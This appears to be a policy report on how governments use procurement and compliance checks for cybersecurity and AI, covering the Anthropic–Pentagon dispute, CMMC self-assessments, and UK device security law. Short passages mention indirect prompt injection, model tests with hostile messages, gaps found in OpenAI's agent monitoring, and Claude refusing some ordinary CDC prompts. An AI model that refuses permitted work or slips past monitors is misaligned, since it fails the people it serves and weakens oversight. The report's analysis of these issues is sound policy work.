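The March draft placed about 31 separate duties on contractors. The count depends on how one divides the paragraphs, but other divisions give similar proportions.

| Subject | Duties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Government data, custom work and freedom to change supplier | 14 | Delete all government data when the contract ends |
| Disclosure, supply chain and administration | 10 | Report a security incident within 72 hours |
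| AI safety | 4 | Give the government a means of human oversight |
| Content | 2 | Keep answers politically neutral |
| Government's freedom to use the system | 1 | Do not refuse requests on the supplier's own policy |

The four that this report counts as safety duties were to provide the means for human oversight and intervention, to give notice within seven days if a change weakened the safety guardrails, to have a process for reducing problems such as bias and illegal content, and to provide tools that let the government run its own tests, including safety tests. Truthfulness would be a fifth if a wrong answer counts as harm, as it probably should when a chatbot wrongly tells someone they don't qualify for a benefit.

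These duties are weak. The seven-day notice period starts when the supplier identifies the change, so an agency could use a model with weaker guardrails for a week or more before hearing about it. The supplier isn't required to restore the guardrails. The government may test for safety but doesn't have to, and the draft set no pass mark. The final clause keeps the seven-day notice and the government's right to test.

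The clause does better on security, though mainly for the government's data. Contractors must keep this data separate from other customers' data, restrict who can see it and log every time a person views it. An assessor can check most of these requirements. But the March draft did not mention indirect prompt injection, which threatens the data the clause protects.

One disclosure requirement could have discouraged safety work. Contractors had to reveal whether they had modified a system to comply with any framework other than the federal government's, including commercial frameworks and, on a natural reading, state safety laws.

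### When the buyer wants fewer limits

The right to use AI for any lawful purpose, which GSA dropped in June, was already defence department policy. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The order escalated the department's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The fullest public record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

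US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the written terms, as Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model.

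In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every limit. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He wrote that the company was not second-guessing the department's expertise, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

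The department did not want a supplier to have a veto over its operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He had earlier said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars." The principle behind this position is reasonable, because a government, unlike a company, answers to courts, Congress and voters for how it fights. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The disagreement was about whether existing law limited these two uses enough.

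Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. The department then issued formal designations under two separate laws, which is why the case went to two courts (Anthropic, 2026).

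On 27 August the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process and had misapplied one of the two laws. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The judge noted that the department had kept pursuing a contract after the ban and was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

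Four weeks later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When the same court refused to suspend the designation in April, it gave weight to the "active military conflict" under way and to the danger of judges managing how the department obtains AI (MeriTalk). Anthropic disagreed with the September ruling and was considering further review. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors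 uncertain.

The cases were more about the government's punishment of Anthropic than about its demand for a model without the supplier's own limits. The California court said it was undisputed that the department may choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic's lawyer argued on appeal that the government could simply have stopped buying (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). So a government buyer may insist on a model without those limits and buy from another supplier if the first one refuses.

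One difficulty with spreading AI safety requirements through contracts is that they may not protect the buyer. A department that requires a supplier to patch its laptops is protecting its own files, so it has good reason to want the control. An AI safety requirement may instead protect other people, such as those whose messages a surveillance system reads, and the buyer may see it only as an obstacle to its work.

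Supplier restrictions on AI models sometimes get in the way of government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. A blanket ban on supplier restrictions would also have solved the problem, but an adjustment for one customer with a good reason to ask was enough.

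### Buyers that ask for more

Other governments have used purchasing to add conditions. In March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state departments to draw up certifications in which AI suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. He also told the state to do its own review of federal supply chain risk labels, so that a company banned by the federal government might still sell to California.

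These certifications would be closer to AI safety requirements than most of GSA's clause. But a supplier can explain its safeguards without showing that they work, so California would need someone to test them before buyers could learn much from a certificate.

In Europe, the concern has mostly been foreign control. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set "sovereignty" requirements for the cloud companies that public bodies may buy from, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. Sovereignty here broadly means keeping data and services out of the reach of foreign governments. These requirements are the counterpart of GSA's preference for American models, and a supplier could meet either with a model that has no safeguards against misuse.

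### How much buying power governments have

Procurement requirements work best on companies that need the sale. Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, made 73% of its 2024 sales to the US government. The share is far smaller for the leading AI developers. Anthropic's agreement with the defence department was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate the company reported in February 2026, the month of the ban.

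That understates the government's importance, because Anthropic also sold to other agencies and through contractors. But even if its government revenue were five times as large, it would be under 4% of the total. AI developers have also been willing to sell to the government for almost nothing. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic and GSA agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Companies presumably make such offers to win later sales and to have the government as a reference customer, so the government has more influence than its spending alone would give it. But it still can't threaten a developer with the loss of most of its income, as it can a shipyard.

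The government can make a stronger threat by telling its contractors whom they may deal with. The defence department's designation stops them from using Claude on its contracts, and Hegseth's original ban would have cut Anthropic off from them completely. A company that can absorb the loss of $100 million a year may not be able to absorb the loss of every customer that also works for the defence department. The judge in California found that the government's actions threatened to cripple Anthropic, while the appeals court described a "relatively contained" financial risk when it refused to suspend the designation. The California court also held that the wider ban went beyond what the law allows, so a government could not count on using the same threat to enforce a safety rule.

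The government's ordinary buying power is greatest over the companies between the developer and the agency. Palantir, for example, earned more than half of its 2024 revenue from governments. Turning down contracts with GSA's clause would be hard for Palantir, which may be one reason it fought the clause so hard. But these companies mostly build on models that others trained, and they can't change what a model learned in training.

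An AI developer can also meet a government's terms without changing what it sells to everyone else. A Cyber Essentials certificate normally covers a firm's whole office, so a firm that certifies to win one contract protects all of its customers' files. Anthropic, by contrast, built a separate set of models for national security customers, Claude Gov, with its own usage terms and more limited monitoring. A safety requirement in a government contract might therefore improve only the government's models and leave the public's unchanged. Equally, when a department insists on fewer limits, those limits can stay in place for everyone else.

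## How compliance is checked

An order or a contract term does little unless someone checks whether the organisation has obeyed it. Governments have five main ways to check, and the cheapest leave most of the judgement to the organisation.

| Method | Example | Main cost | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration | A US defence contractor reports its own score | The company's own time | Lies, misreadings and wishful thinking |
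| Reviewed questionnaire | Basic Cyber Essentials | A fixed fee | Answers that look right but aren't true |
| Outside technical test | Cyber Essentials Plus, CMMC Level 2 certificate | An assessor's fee, about $31,000 for a small US defence firm | Faults on machines outside the sample, or that appear after the visit |
| Government audit | US defence department's own assessors | Public money and scarce staff | Everything at the organisations nobody visits |
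| Penalty for false statements | US False Claims Act | Legal work on each case | Honest mistakes, and lies that nobody reports |

Assessment prices vary widely even within one programme. According to GAO, the US defence department's estimates for a single assessment ran from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. Pye Tait Consulting's *Process Evaluation of the Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2023) found that organisations in Britain spent an average of £4,941 on getting Cyber Essentials. That figure leaves out outliers and includes consultants, equipment and software as well as the assessment itself.

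An outside test is much harder to cheat on than a questionnaire, but it usually covers only a sample. Suppose 20 of a firm's 200 laptops are missing an update. An assessor who checks five at random has a 59% chance of picking only patched ones. Checking 20 cuts that chance to about 11% but takes roughly four times as long.

### Declared scores and audited scores

The US defence department provides the clearest comparisons, because its contractors score their own compliance and government assessors sometimes calculate the same score. A company starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for each SP 800-171 requirement it hasn't met, down to a minimum of minus 203. The Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020) sets out three depths of assessment. The contractor does the Basic one, and government staff do the Medium and High ones. The Department of Defense's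 *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns Basic scores a confidence level of "Low" because the contractor generates them.

MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142. MORSECORP corrected the government's record only in June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena about its security. The company paid $4.6 million and accepted responsibility for these facts, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

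Some of its failures were hard to miss. For three years it had no consolidated written security plan for its systems, although its contracts required one. Others were easier to overlook in good faith, such as using an email host without checking that the host met the government's standard for cloud services. But good faith cannot explain why it stayed silent for eleven months after the consultant's warning.

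LOGZONE, the Alabama contractor that settled with the government in June 2026, had reported a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors scored it at minus 170 in 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). The government alleged that controls had been missing since May 2021, before LOGZONE reported its score, though the company's security could in principle have worsened in the more than two years between the two scores. LOGZONE did not admit liability, and the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* notes that the claims are only allegations.

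Prosecutors pick bad cases, so these two cannot show how common the problem is. The DoD Office of Inspector General looked more widely in 2019, in the audit that helped bring about CMMC, but covered only ten companies. It chose 26 contractors without statistical sampling, then dropped 17 because their contracts had expired, they held no controlled information, or they kept it on government systems. It added one company from an earlier audit. The five audits the office published on the subject between 2018 and 2023 found that contractors applied the requirements inconsistently (DoD Office of Inspector General).

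In 2022 David McKeown, then a senior official in the Defense Department's technology office, told a conference that most vendors the department assessed had failed. Government Executive's *Contractors’ Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities* (2022) does not give the number of companies, and the department may well have chosen vendors it was worried about. McKeown also said that only about 1% of contractors used the department's free security services. He thought companies feared that word would get out if the department looked at their networks and found them "abysmal".

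The department could measure how far contractors' self-assessed scores differ from government scores, because it keeps both in the same database. It could assess a random sample of contractors and publish the average difference without naming anyone.

Surveys by companies that sell compliance products are a poor substitute for checks, and two from 2026 disagree. CyberSheath found 65% of 302 contractors very or extremely confident that their CMMC score was accurate, down from 89% a year earlier (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). Kiteworks found 96% of 273 contractors confident that their score would withstand review, though only 60% had a current one on file (SecurityInfoWatch, *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors*).

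The CyberSheath survey also gives some support to declarations. Contractors reported an average score of 51, far below the perfect score of 110, so many companies admit to large gaps. The contract rules make this easier by letting a contractor have a plan for meeting a requirement it has not yet met. A declaration can therefore be useful to a buyer when the company loses little by telling the truth. If a contract demands a perfect score, companies are under more pressure to report one.

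People also overrate their security when they gain nothing by doing so. In the survey for DSIT's impact evaluation, 516 British organisations that had never held Cyber Essentials were about as confident in their understanding of cyber security as those that had. The audit of the department that runs Australia's Parliament House is further evidence of this.

### Penalties for false statements

A signed statement of compliance carries more weight when a false one can lead to large penalties. Under the US False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money is liable for three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of what it recovers, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The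 whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000.

"Knowingly" covers more than deliberate lying. Reckless disregard for the truth is enough, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to look.

In the year to September 2025 the Justice Department recovered more than $52 million in cyber security cases, triple the previous year's amount (Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026)). The money came from nine settlements, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*, which also reports that the aerospace company Honeywell agreed in September 2026 to pay $2,042,518 over one business unit's failings. Enforcement therefore reaches large companies as well as small ones, but very few of either. About 80,000 defence contractors need Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov, so even if all nine settlements had involved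 such firms, that would be about one for every 9,000.

Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) calculates that LOGZONE's settlement was twice the government's loss. If a company gains about as much from cheating as the government loses, a penalty of that size outweighs the gain, on average, only when the government catches more than half of the cheats. It catches far fewer than half, although the publicity and legal fees must add something to the deterrent.

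The Act also depends on somebody knowing the truth and having a reason to report it. A large contractor has security staff who can see that the declared score is wrong, but a workshop whose owner both looks after the computers and signs the declaration has nobody else to blow the whistle. LOGZONE's case apparently had no whistleblower, and the government's own assessment produced the evidence. Even a few audits therefore help, both by checking the companies audited and by making it riskier for others to sign false declarations.

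### Building a market of assessors

Governments have too few inspectors to visit everyone, so most large schemes rely on private assessors. In Britain, demand for them grew gradually. Certification Bodies issued fewer than 500 certificates in January 2017 and just under 3,500 in January 2023, according to Pye Tait Consulting. By DSIT's 2024 evaluation, the network had over 340 Certification Bodies and over 900 assessors.

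That is fewer than three assessors per company. At the latest volumes, each Certification Body issues about 130 certificates a year, so for many of them certification is probably a sideline to other IT services. This makes entering the market safer, because a company's survival doesn't depend on the government keeping the scheme going. American assessment firms took that risk and lost most of their expected customers when the department suspended Phase II.

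Some demand for certification survived the pause in CMMC's Phase 2. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which 78% of defence contractors said they were still working towards certification or already had a Level 2 certificate. Redspin, the company that ran the survey, works in CMMC assessment, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

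Private assessors have a conflict of interest because the organisation being assessed chooses and pays them. In Britain, they often help the organisation get certified too. Pye Tait Consulting found that two-thirds of organisations needed help during certification and that the Certification Body was the most common source of it. This is good for security, since a small firm may have nobody else to ask, but an assessor who has coached a client will be reluctant to fail it. The British scheme's 1.1% failure rate could therefore reflect either effective coaching or lenient assessment.

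Somebody therefore has to check the assessors, and the American programme did this badly at first. The defence department's inspector general examined 11 authorised assessment firms and found good documentation for 10 of the 12 conditions a firm had to meet, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). But two firms had been authorised without signing the required agreement and code of conduct, and four without anyone confirming that their head of quality control held the right certificates. These paperwork failures don't prove that any assessment was wrong, but they do show that The Cyber AB had not applied its own checklist when it approved the firms.

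For two assessors to reach the same verdict, they must agree on which systems are in scope, what evidence to collect and what counts as a pass. The first assessor must also leave a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the check. For the 14-day update rule, an assessor can record the device, its software version and the date the vendor released the newer version, and a colleague can confirm the result from those notes.

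It is hard to make assessments repeatable even with five controls. Most organisations in Pye Tait Consulting's study wanted clearer assessment requirements, especially where the existing ones were too open to interpretation.

### Conformity assessment for AI

For AI security, the first step is to agree what an assessor should look at. ETSI plans a companion to EN 304 223 for this purpose, which techUK identifies as TS 104 216. Such a specification can make assessors' records consistent, but two assessors can still reach different verdicts where the standard has no pass mark. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that helps organisations use AI standards, expects the baseline to make it easier to produce evidence for audits and for customers' checks on suppliers.

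Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide to conformity assessment under the EU's AI law. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA wrote it while the detailed European standards were still awaiting approval.

Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it reviews its own performance. An auditor reads the policies, interviews staff and checks that the organisation follows its own procedures. The certificate applies to the organisation's management system, so it doesn't show that any particular model resists hostile instructions or refuses dangerous requests.

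Evidence from ISO 27001, an older, related standard for managing information security, suggests how large that gap can be. Many companies regard it as more demanding than Cyber Essentials. Yet among 53 organisations in DSIT's evaluation that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, and ISO 27001 lets an organisation choose controls to suit its own risks, so these organisations were not necessarily breaking any rule. But if a certified management system can leave gaps in well-understood controls such as firewalls and updates, it can leave larger ones in AI, where the right controls are not yet settled.

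### Who can test a model

Testing the model itself takes skills that few people have, and often access that only the developer can give.

| Access | Who usually has it | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| The released product | Anyone with an account | Refusals, and responses to hostile instructions |
| A model before release, sometimes with its safeguards off | Government institutes and a few invited groups | Dangerous capabilities, and how much the safeguards hold back |
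| The developer's internal systems, logs and staff | Reviewers whom the developer invites | Protection of weights, monitoring, and whether the developer follows its own rules |
| A deployer's accounts and settings | Any assessor the deployer hires | Permissions, human approvals and logs |

Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, do most of the official testing of unreleased models. Both have relied largely on agreements with developers for early access. Neither issues certificates, and a good result from either is not a government approval.

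Their tests can also be hard to repeat. A detail of the test environment can affect a result even when specialists run the test, as the setup error that gave OpenAI's models extra access in AISI's hardest simulation shows. Another team could not rerun that test without AISI's simulated network, and publishing the network would spoil the test. AISI could reduce the problem by letting a second institute run the same test privately and publishing both results.

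Independent groups sometimes see parts of a company that the government institutes don't. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and reported gaps in it. Reviews like this can reveal more than a questionnaire because the reviewers can try to defeat a safeguard instead of reading about it. But the developer decides whether to have a review, who does it and how much they see, so a developer with something to hide can avoid one. McKeown's contractors had the same choice, and they turned down free help rather than let the government look at their networks.

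Nobody keeps an official register of organisations able to test the most advanced models. Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024, but the members differ greatly in staffing and in access to models. Even including private groups such as METR and Apollo Research, probably fewer than twenty organisations worldwide have both the skill and a record of getting access before release, compared with more than 340 Certification Bodies for Cyber Essentials.

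The two groups would have different jobs, so the comparison is less alarming than it looks. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so twenty evaluators could examine all of them several times a year if developers had to give them access. There are hundreds of thousands of deployers, but ordinary security assessors are already familiar with much of what a deployer controls. An assessor who can check which staff have administrator accounts can learn to check whether an AI assistant can send payments without approval. The assessors would need training and a marking scheme, both of which cost far less than building a second AISI.

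The shortage of evaluators who don't depend on the developer's goodwill is more serious. A law or contract could give them a right of access, and the government could choose the evaluator or pay the fee. Without such measures, buyers have to rely mostly on what developers declare about their own models.

Penalties could make those declarations more reliable if the statements are specific enough to be proved false. A supplier that promises "reasonable efforts" to make its model accurate, as GSA's clause requires, would be hard to prosecute for breaking that promise. If it instead declares that a named version of the model obeyed 4 of 300 hostile messages in a test on 3 March, an auditor can ask for the test records, and any employee who saw a different number has a reason to report it.

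## From voluntary code to law: connected consumer devices

Anyone with a web browser can check some declarations, such as a company's claim that it has a page where the public can report security flaws in its products. Since April 2024, British law has required such a page from most manufacturers of internet-connected consumer products sold in the UK, such as video doorbells, baby monitors and televisions. The requirement began as voluntary advice in 2018 and entered a European standard in 2020. Versions of it now appear in Australian and EU law.

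### Thirteen guidelines

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published its voluntary *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* in October 2018. "IoT" stands for the internet of things, meaning everyday objects that connect to the internet. DCMS wrote the code with the NCSC after talking to industry, consumer groups and academics.

Default passwords came first on the list. DCMS explained that many devices left the factory with the same username and password, such as "admin" for both, and that manufacturers expected buyers to change them. An attacker who knew a default login could therefore use it on any device that shared it and whose owner hadn't changed it.

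The second guideline was to have a policy for receiving reports of flaws, and the third was to keep software updated. SAFECode's *UK Releases Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* lists the other ten, which include communicating securely, coping with outages, checking input data and making it easy for consumers to delete personal data.

ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and then, in June 2020, into a European standard, EN 303 645, whose 13 sets of requirements match the code's. The UK later took its AI security code to ETSI in the same way. The UK government introduced a bill on connected products in November 2021, which became the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022. Ministers made the detailed regulations in September 2023, and the duties took effect on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code. DSIT's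 *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024) calls this the world's first legislation on the security of such products.

### The three that became law

DCMS's *消费类物联网设备安全行为准则*, the official Chinese translation of the code, gives priority to the first three guidelines because they would bring the largest security benefit in the short term. These three later became law. They are also easier to turn into a legal test than most of the others, because an inspector can establish whether two cameras share a password, whereas being "resilient to outages" is a matter of degree.

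The legal duties are narrower than the guidelines. The table compares the code with the regulations that set out those duties, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023).

| Subject | Guideline in the code | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | No universal default passwords | Each password is unique to the product or chosen by the user, and hard to guess |
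| Flaws | Have a policy for receiving reports | Publish a contact, and say when a person reporting a flaw will get an acknowledgement and progress updates |
| Updates | Keep software updated | Publish the date until which the product will get security updates |

Only the password rule directly changes the product, while the other two duties make the manufacturer publish information. The regulations set no deadline for fixing reported flaws and no minimum period for updates, so a company can comply by promising six months of updates. However, a manufacturer cannot shorten the update period after publishing it, and must show it on its own website beside the product's main features, so buyers who check can compare products.

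Manufacturers found publishing an end date for updates the hardest duty to meet. DSIT's researchers surveyed them between November 2023 and April 2024, just before the law took effect. Of the 33 that answered, 19 already had a contact for reporting flaws on all their products and 17 met the password rule, but only 9 had published update periods. Manufacturers often depend on other companies for parts and software, so promising updates until a given date means relying on suppliers they don't control.

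The 33 manufacturers that took part were fewer than a tenth of the 394 the researchers had identified. Some others refused for fear of revealing that they didn't comply. When the researchers checked public information on 70 companies, they found evidence of a reporting contact at only 24.

Industry representatives strongly supported a baseline and liked the government's decision to start with a few requirements. They complained mainly about timing, because the law covers products "made available" in the UK after April 2024, including stock that manufacturers had already shipped. Companies warned that they might have to scrap goods they could not change.

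### Who enforces the law

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the national regulator for consumer products, enforces the law. It can order a company to fix a breach, stop selling a product or recall it. It can also fine the company up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues after the deadline for paying. OPSS publishes details of the notices and penalties it issues, according to its *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024).

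The published record shows little sign that OPSS has used these powers. OPSS listed 15 formal actions for April to September 2025, mostly about safety glass and fire-rated plywood. Its next list, for the six months to March 2026, had five. None of the 20 was taken under the device security law. The closest was a notice about how a network cable burned.

OPSS may have settled cases with advice, so that doesn't prove it has been idle. In *Regulations*, it promises a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach that takes account of how new the law is. But a manufacturer reading these lists would have little reason to fear a fine.

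No outside body has to test a product before it goes on sale, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. The manufacturer signs a statement of compliance, which must accompany the product, and must keep it for at least ten years. The government must review the regulations and publish its first report by April 2029.

### Uptake before and after

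The longest record of uptake covers the duty to receive reports of flaws. Every year since 2018, the consultancy Copper Horse has counted the manufacturers that offer a public way to report flaws, and the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes the results. The researchers list the manufacturers of the best-selling connected products at popular online shops around the world, then search each one's website for a policy or contact. The sample has grown from 332 manufacturers to 491 (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*).

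| Year | Manufacturers with a public way to report flaws | Stage of the British rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Voluntary code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | ETSI specification |
| 2020 | 18.9% | European standard |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Bill introduced |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Act passed |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Regulations made |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Duties in force |
| 2025 | 40.5% | First full year |

Between 2018 and 2022 the share rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year. At that pace it would have reached about 40% in 2025, almost exactly the actual figure. By this calculation, the law accounts for almost none of the increase.

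The calculation probably understates the law's effect, because Copper Horse added more than 100 manufacturers in 2023, many of them apparently less established, and the share fell. Measured from that wider sample, uptake rose by 16.5 points in two years. Growth at the old pace would account for 8.7 of those points, leaving 7.8, a little under half, that the law might explain. Other causes, such as the approach of similar rules in the EU, may explain some of that remainder. However, the law may also have contributed to the earlier growth, since companies knew for years that governments were planning one.

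A change in what the policies contain is better evidence of the law's effect. British law requires manufacturers to say when they will reply to a report, and Copper Horse separately records whether policies include information on timing. Neve and Rogers (2024), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024*, found that the number of manufacturers with both a policy and some information on timing rose from 42 to 97 in one year. By 2025 it was 136. The number with a policy but no timing barely changed over the two years, from 65 to 63, so all of the net growth was in policies of the kind British law requires. Several companies cited the Act on the page.

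The law may therefore have done more to shape the policies than to increase their number. The count also includes companies that don't sell in Britain and have no duty under the Act, so not all of the 59% without a policy in 2025 are breaking the law.

Copper Horse also checks the manufacturers of popular devices at particular shops. The table covers the shops sampled in all three years.

| Shops | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
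|---|---|---|---|
| Three British | 23 of 41 (56%) | 31 of 45 (69%) | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| Five in EU countries | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| Three American | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

In the year the law took effect, the British shops improved by 13 points, against five in the EU and seven in the United States. The following year the American shops closed much of the gap without a comparable law. Part of that gain comes from a change in method. Copper Horse began including at most 15 manufacturers from each shop, which halved Walmart's long list of obscure brands. The British law may also have contributed, since a company that publishes a policy for British customers publishes it for everyone. The samples are small, so a gap of a few points means little.

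The share of device makers without an easily found security contact depends heavily on which makers are sampled. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?* surveyed 75 makers of popular connected devices and found that only 28% lacked one.

### How the standard crossed borders

Manufacturers that sell in several countries would rather meet one set of rules, and EN 303 645 made that easier. British law treats a manufacturer as complying if it follows the matching provisions of the standard.

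Britain also accepts other countries' labels. Under the version of the regulations dating from 4 December 2025, a product with a current label from Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, at any level, meets all three British duties and needs no separate statement of compliance. The same applies to a first-level label from Japan's JC-STAR scheme. The British government loses very little by accepting these labels, because the manufacturer would otherwise sign its own statement.

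Australia copied the requirements more directly. Its 2025 rules match the British duties, according to Panesar and colleagues, and apply to consumer products manufactured from 4 March 2026. Companies therefore don't have to scrap older stock, which was British manufacturers' main worry. Unlike the British law, the Australian rules exclude smartphones.

The EU went much further. The Cyber Resilience Act, which it adopted in October 2024, covers nearly all hardware and software with a digital element, not just consumer devices. Products must carry the CE mark, the EU's sign that goods meet its rules, and companies that don't comply can face fines or have their products removed from the market. The dates are staggered:

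- since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting to national authorities and the EU's cyber security agency;
- from 11 December 2027 the whole Act applies, including the duty to have a policy for receiving reports from outside researchers.

A requirement can get weaker as it moves from one text to another. Panesar and colleagues criticised a draft of the European standard on handling flaws because it would let a manufacturer give an ordinary customer service address as its reporting contact. Researchers have had bad experiences with these addresses because the staff who read the messages may not recognise a security report. The EU Act also uses "disclose" to mean telling the authorities about a flaw, while security researchers use it to mean telling the manufacturer. Even the experts Copper Horse consulted didn't agree on what manufacturers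 would have to do.

### A maker, a shop and a visible rule

This baseline could become law fairly easily because a government can hold someone responsible at every step of the supply chain. British law places duties on any company that sells a product under its own name, even if another company built it. DSIT's researchers found that about one in seven of the 1,024 products they examined came from British companies, so most manufacturers are hard for British regulators to reach. Importers and retailers therefore have duties too, which lets OPSS act against a British shop when it can do little about a foreign manufacturer.

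The big shops seem to have responded. In 2025 all the popular manufacturers Copper Horse sampled at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a way to report flaws, compared with only nine of 15 on Amazon's British site. Online marketplaces are the weak point of this approach, and DSIT's researchers found that 88% of the brands they mapped used one. Copper Horse also found a vehicle tracker with no brand on Walmart's website, so nobody could identify the manufacturer to check its security policy or report a flaw.

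In March 2026 the British government opened consultations on product safety proposals that would put stricter duties on marketplaces, according to OPSS. The examples OPSS gives are dangerous goods, and it isn't clear whether the duties would also cover device security.

Because companies' pages for reporting security problems are public, a handful of researchers can check almost 500 companies a year without anybody's permission. But they can see only whether the page exists, not whether anyone answers. Casio added a reporting page that mentioned the British law, but set the permissions on its form so that outsiders couldn't open it. Tefal printed a web address for reports in its product manuals, but the link was dead by 2025. The exercise company Peloton had a working policy but dealt with only 11% of reports within the times recommended by HackerOne, which hosts the policy.

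## AI requirements in law

The UK's AI security code followed the device code's route as far as a European standard, and got there faster. DSIT published the AI code as voluntary guidance in January 2025, ETSI issued it as a technical specification that spring, and the European standard followed in December. The device code took 20 months to reach the same point. But British law doesn't require anyone to follow the AI standard.

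The duties on connected devices began 46 months after their European standard. The same gap would put AI duties in October 2029, so it isn't surprising that there are none yet. It's much less clear that ministers intend to impose them.

### Why Britain chose a voluntary code

Between May and August 2024, DSIT consulted on its plan for a voluntary code, followed by a global standard based on that code. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 that answered the question about the plan, 80% agreed with it and 11% did not.

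Some of those who disagreed wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. DSIT declined, mainly because its own plan had so much support. That support is a weaker reason than it seems, because the consultation asked respondents whether they agreed with the plan, not whether they preferred a voluntary code to a mandatory one. Someone who wanted advice now and a law in five years could have answered yes, and a few respondents did support introducing duties later. Many responses also came from trade bodies, whose members would have had to pay for compliance.

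Another reason was that DSIT's analysis of the alternatives found regulation would be burdensome, particularly for smaller companies. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about financial and other effects, 62% expected such effects, though very few gave figures. DSIT also wanted other countries to agree on the requirements first. It chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast.

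DSIT didn't want the code to be prescriptive. Only 45% of respondents thought the draft had enough detail, though DSIT called this a majority, and 32% thought it did not. DSIT put the extra detail in a separate guide and left the code general. That made the code easier to accept but harder to turn into law than the first three device guidelines had been.

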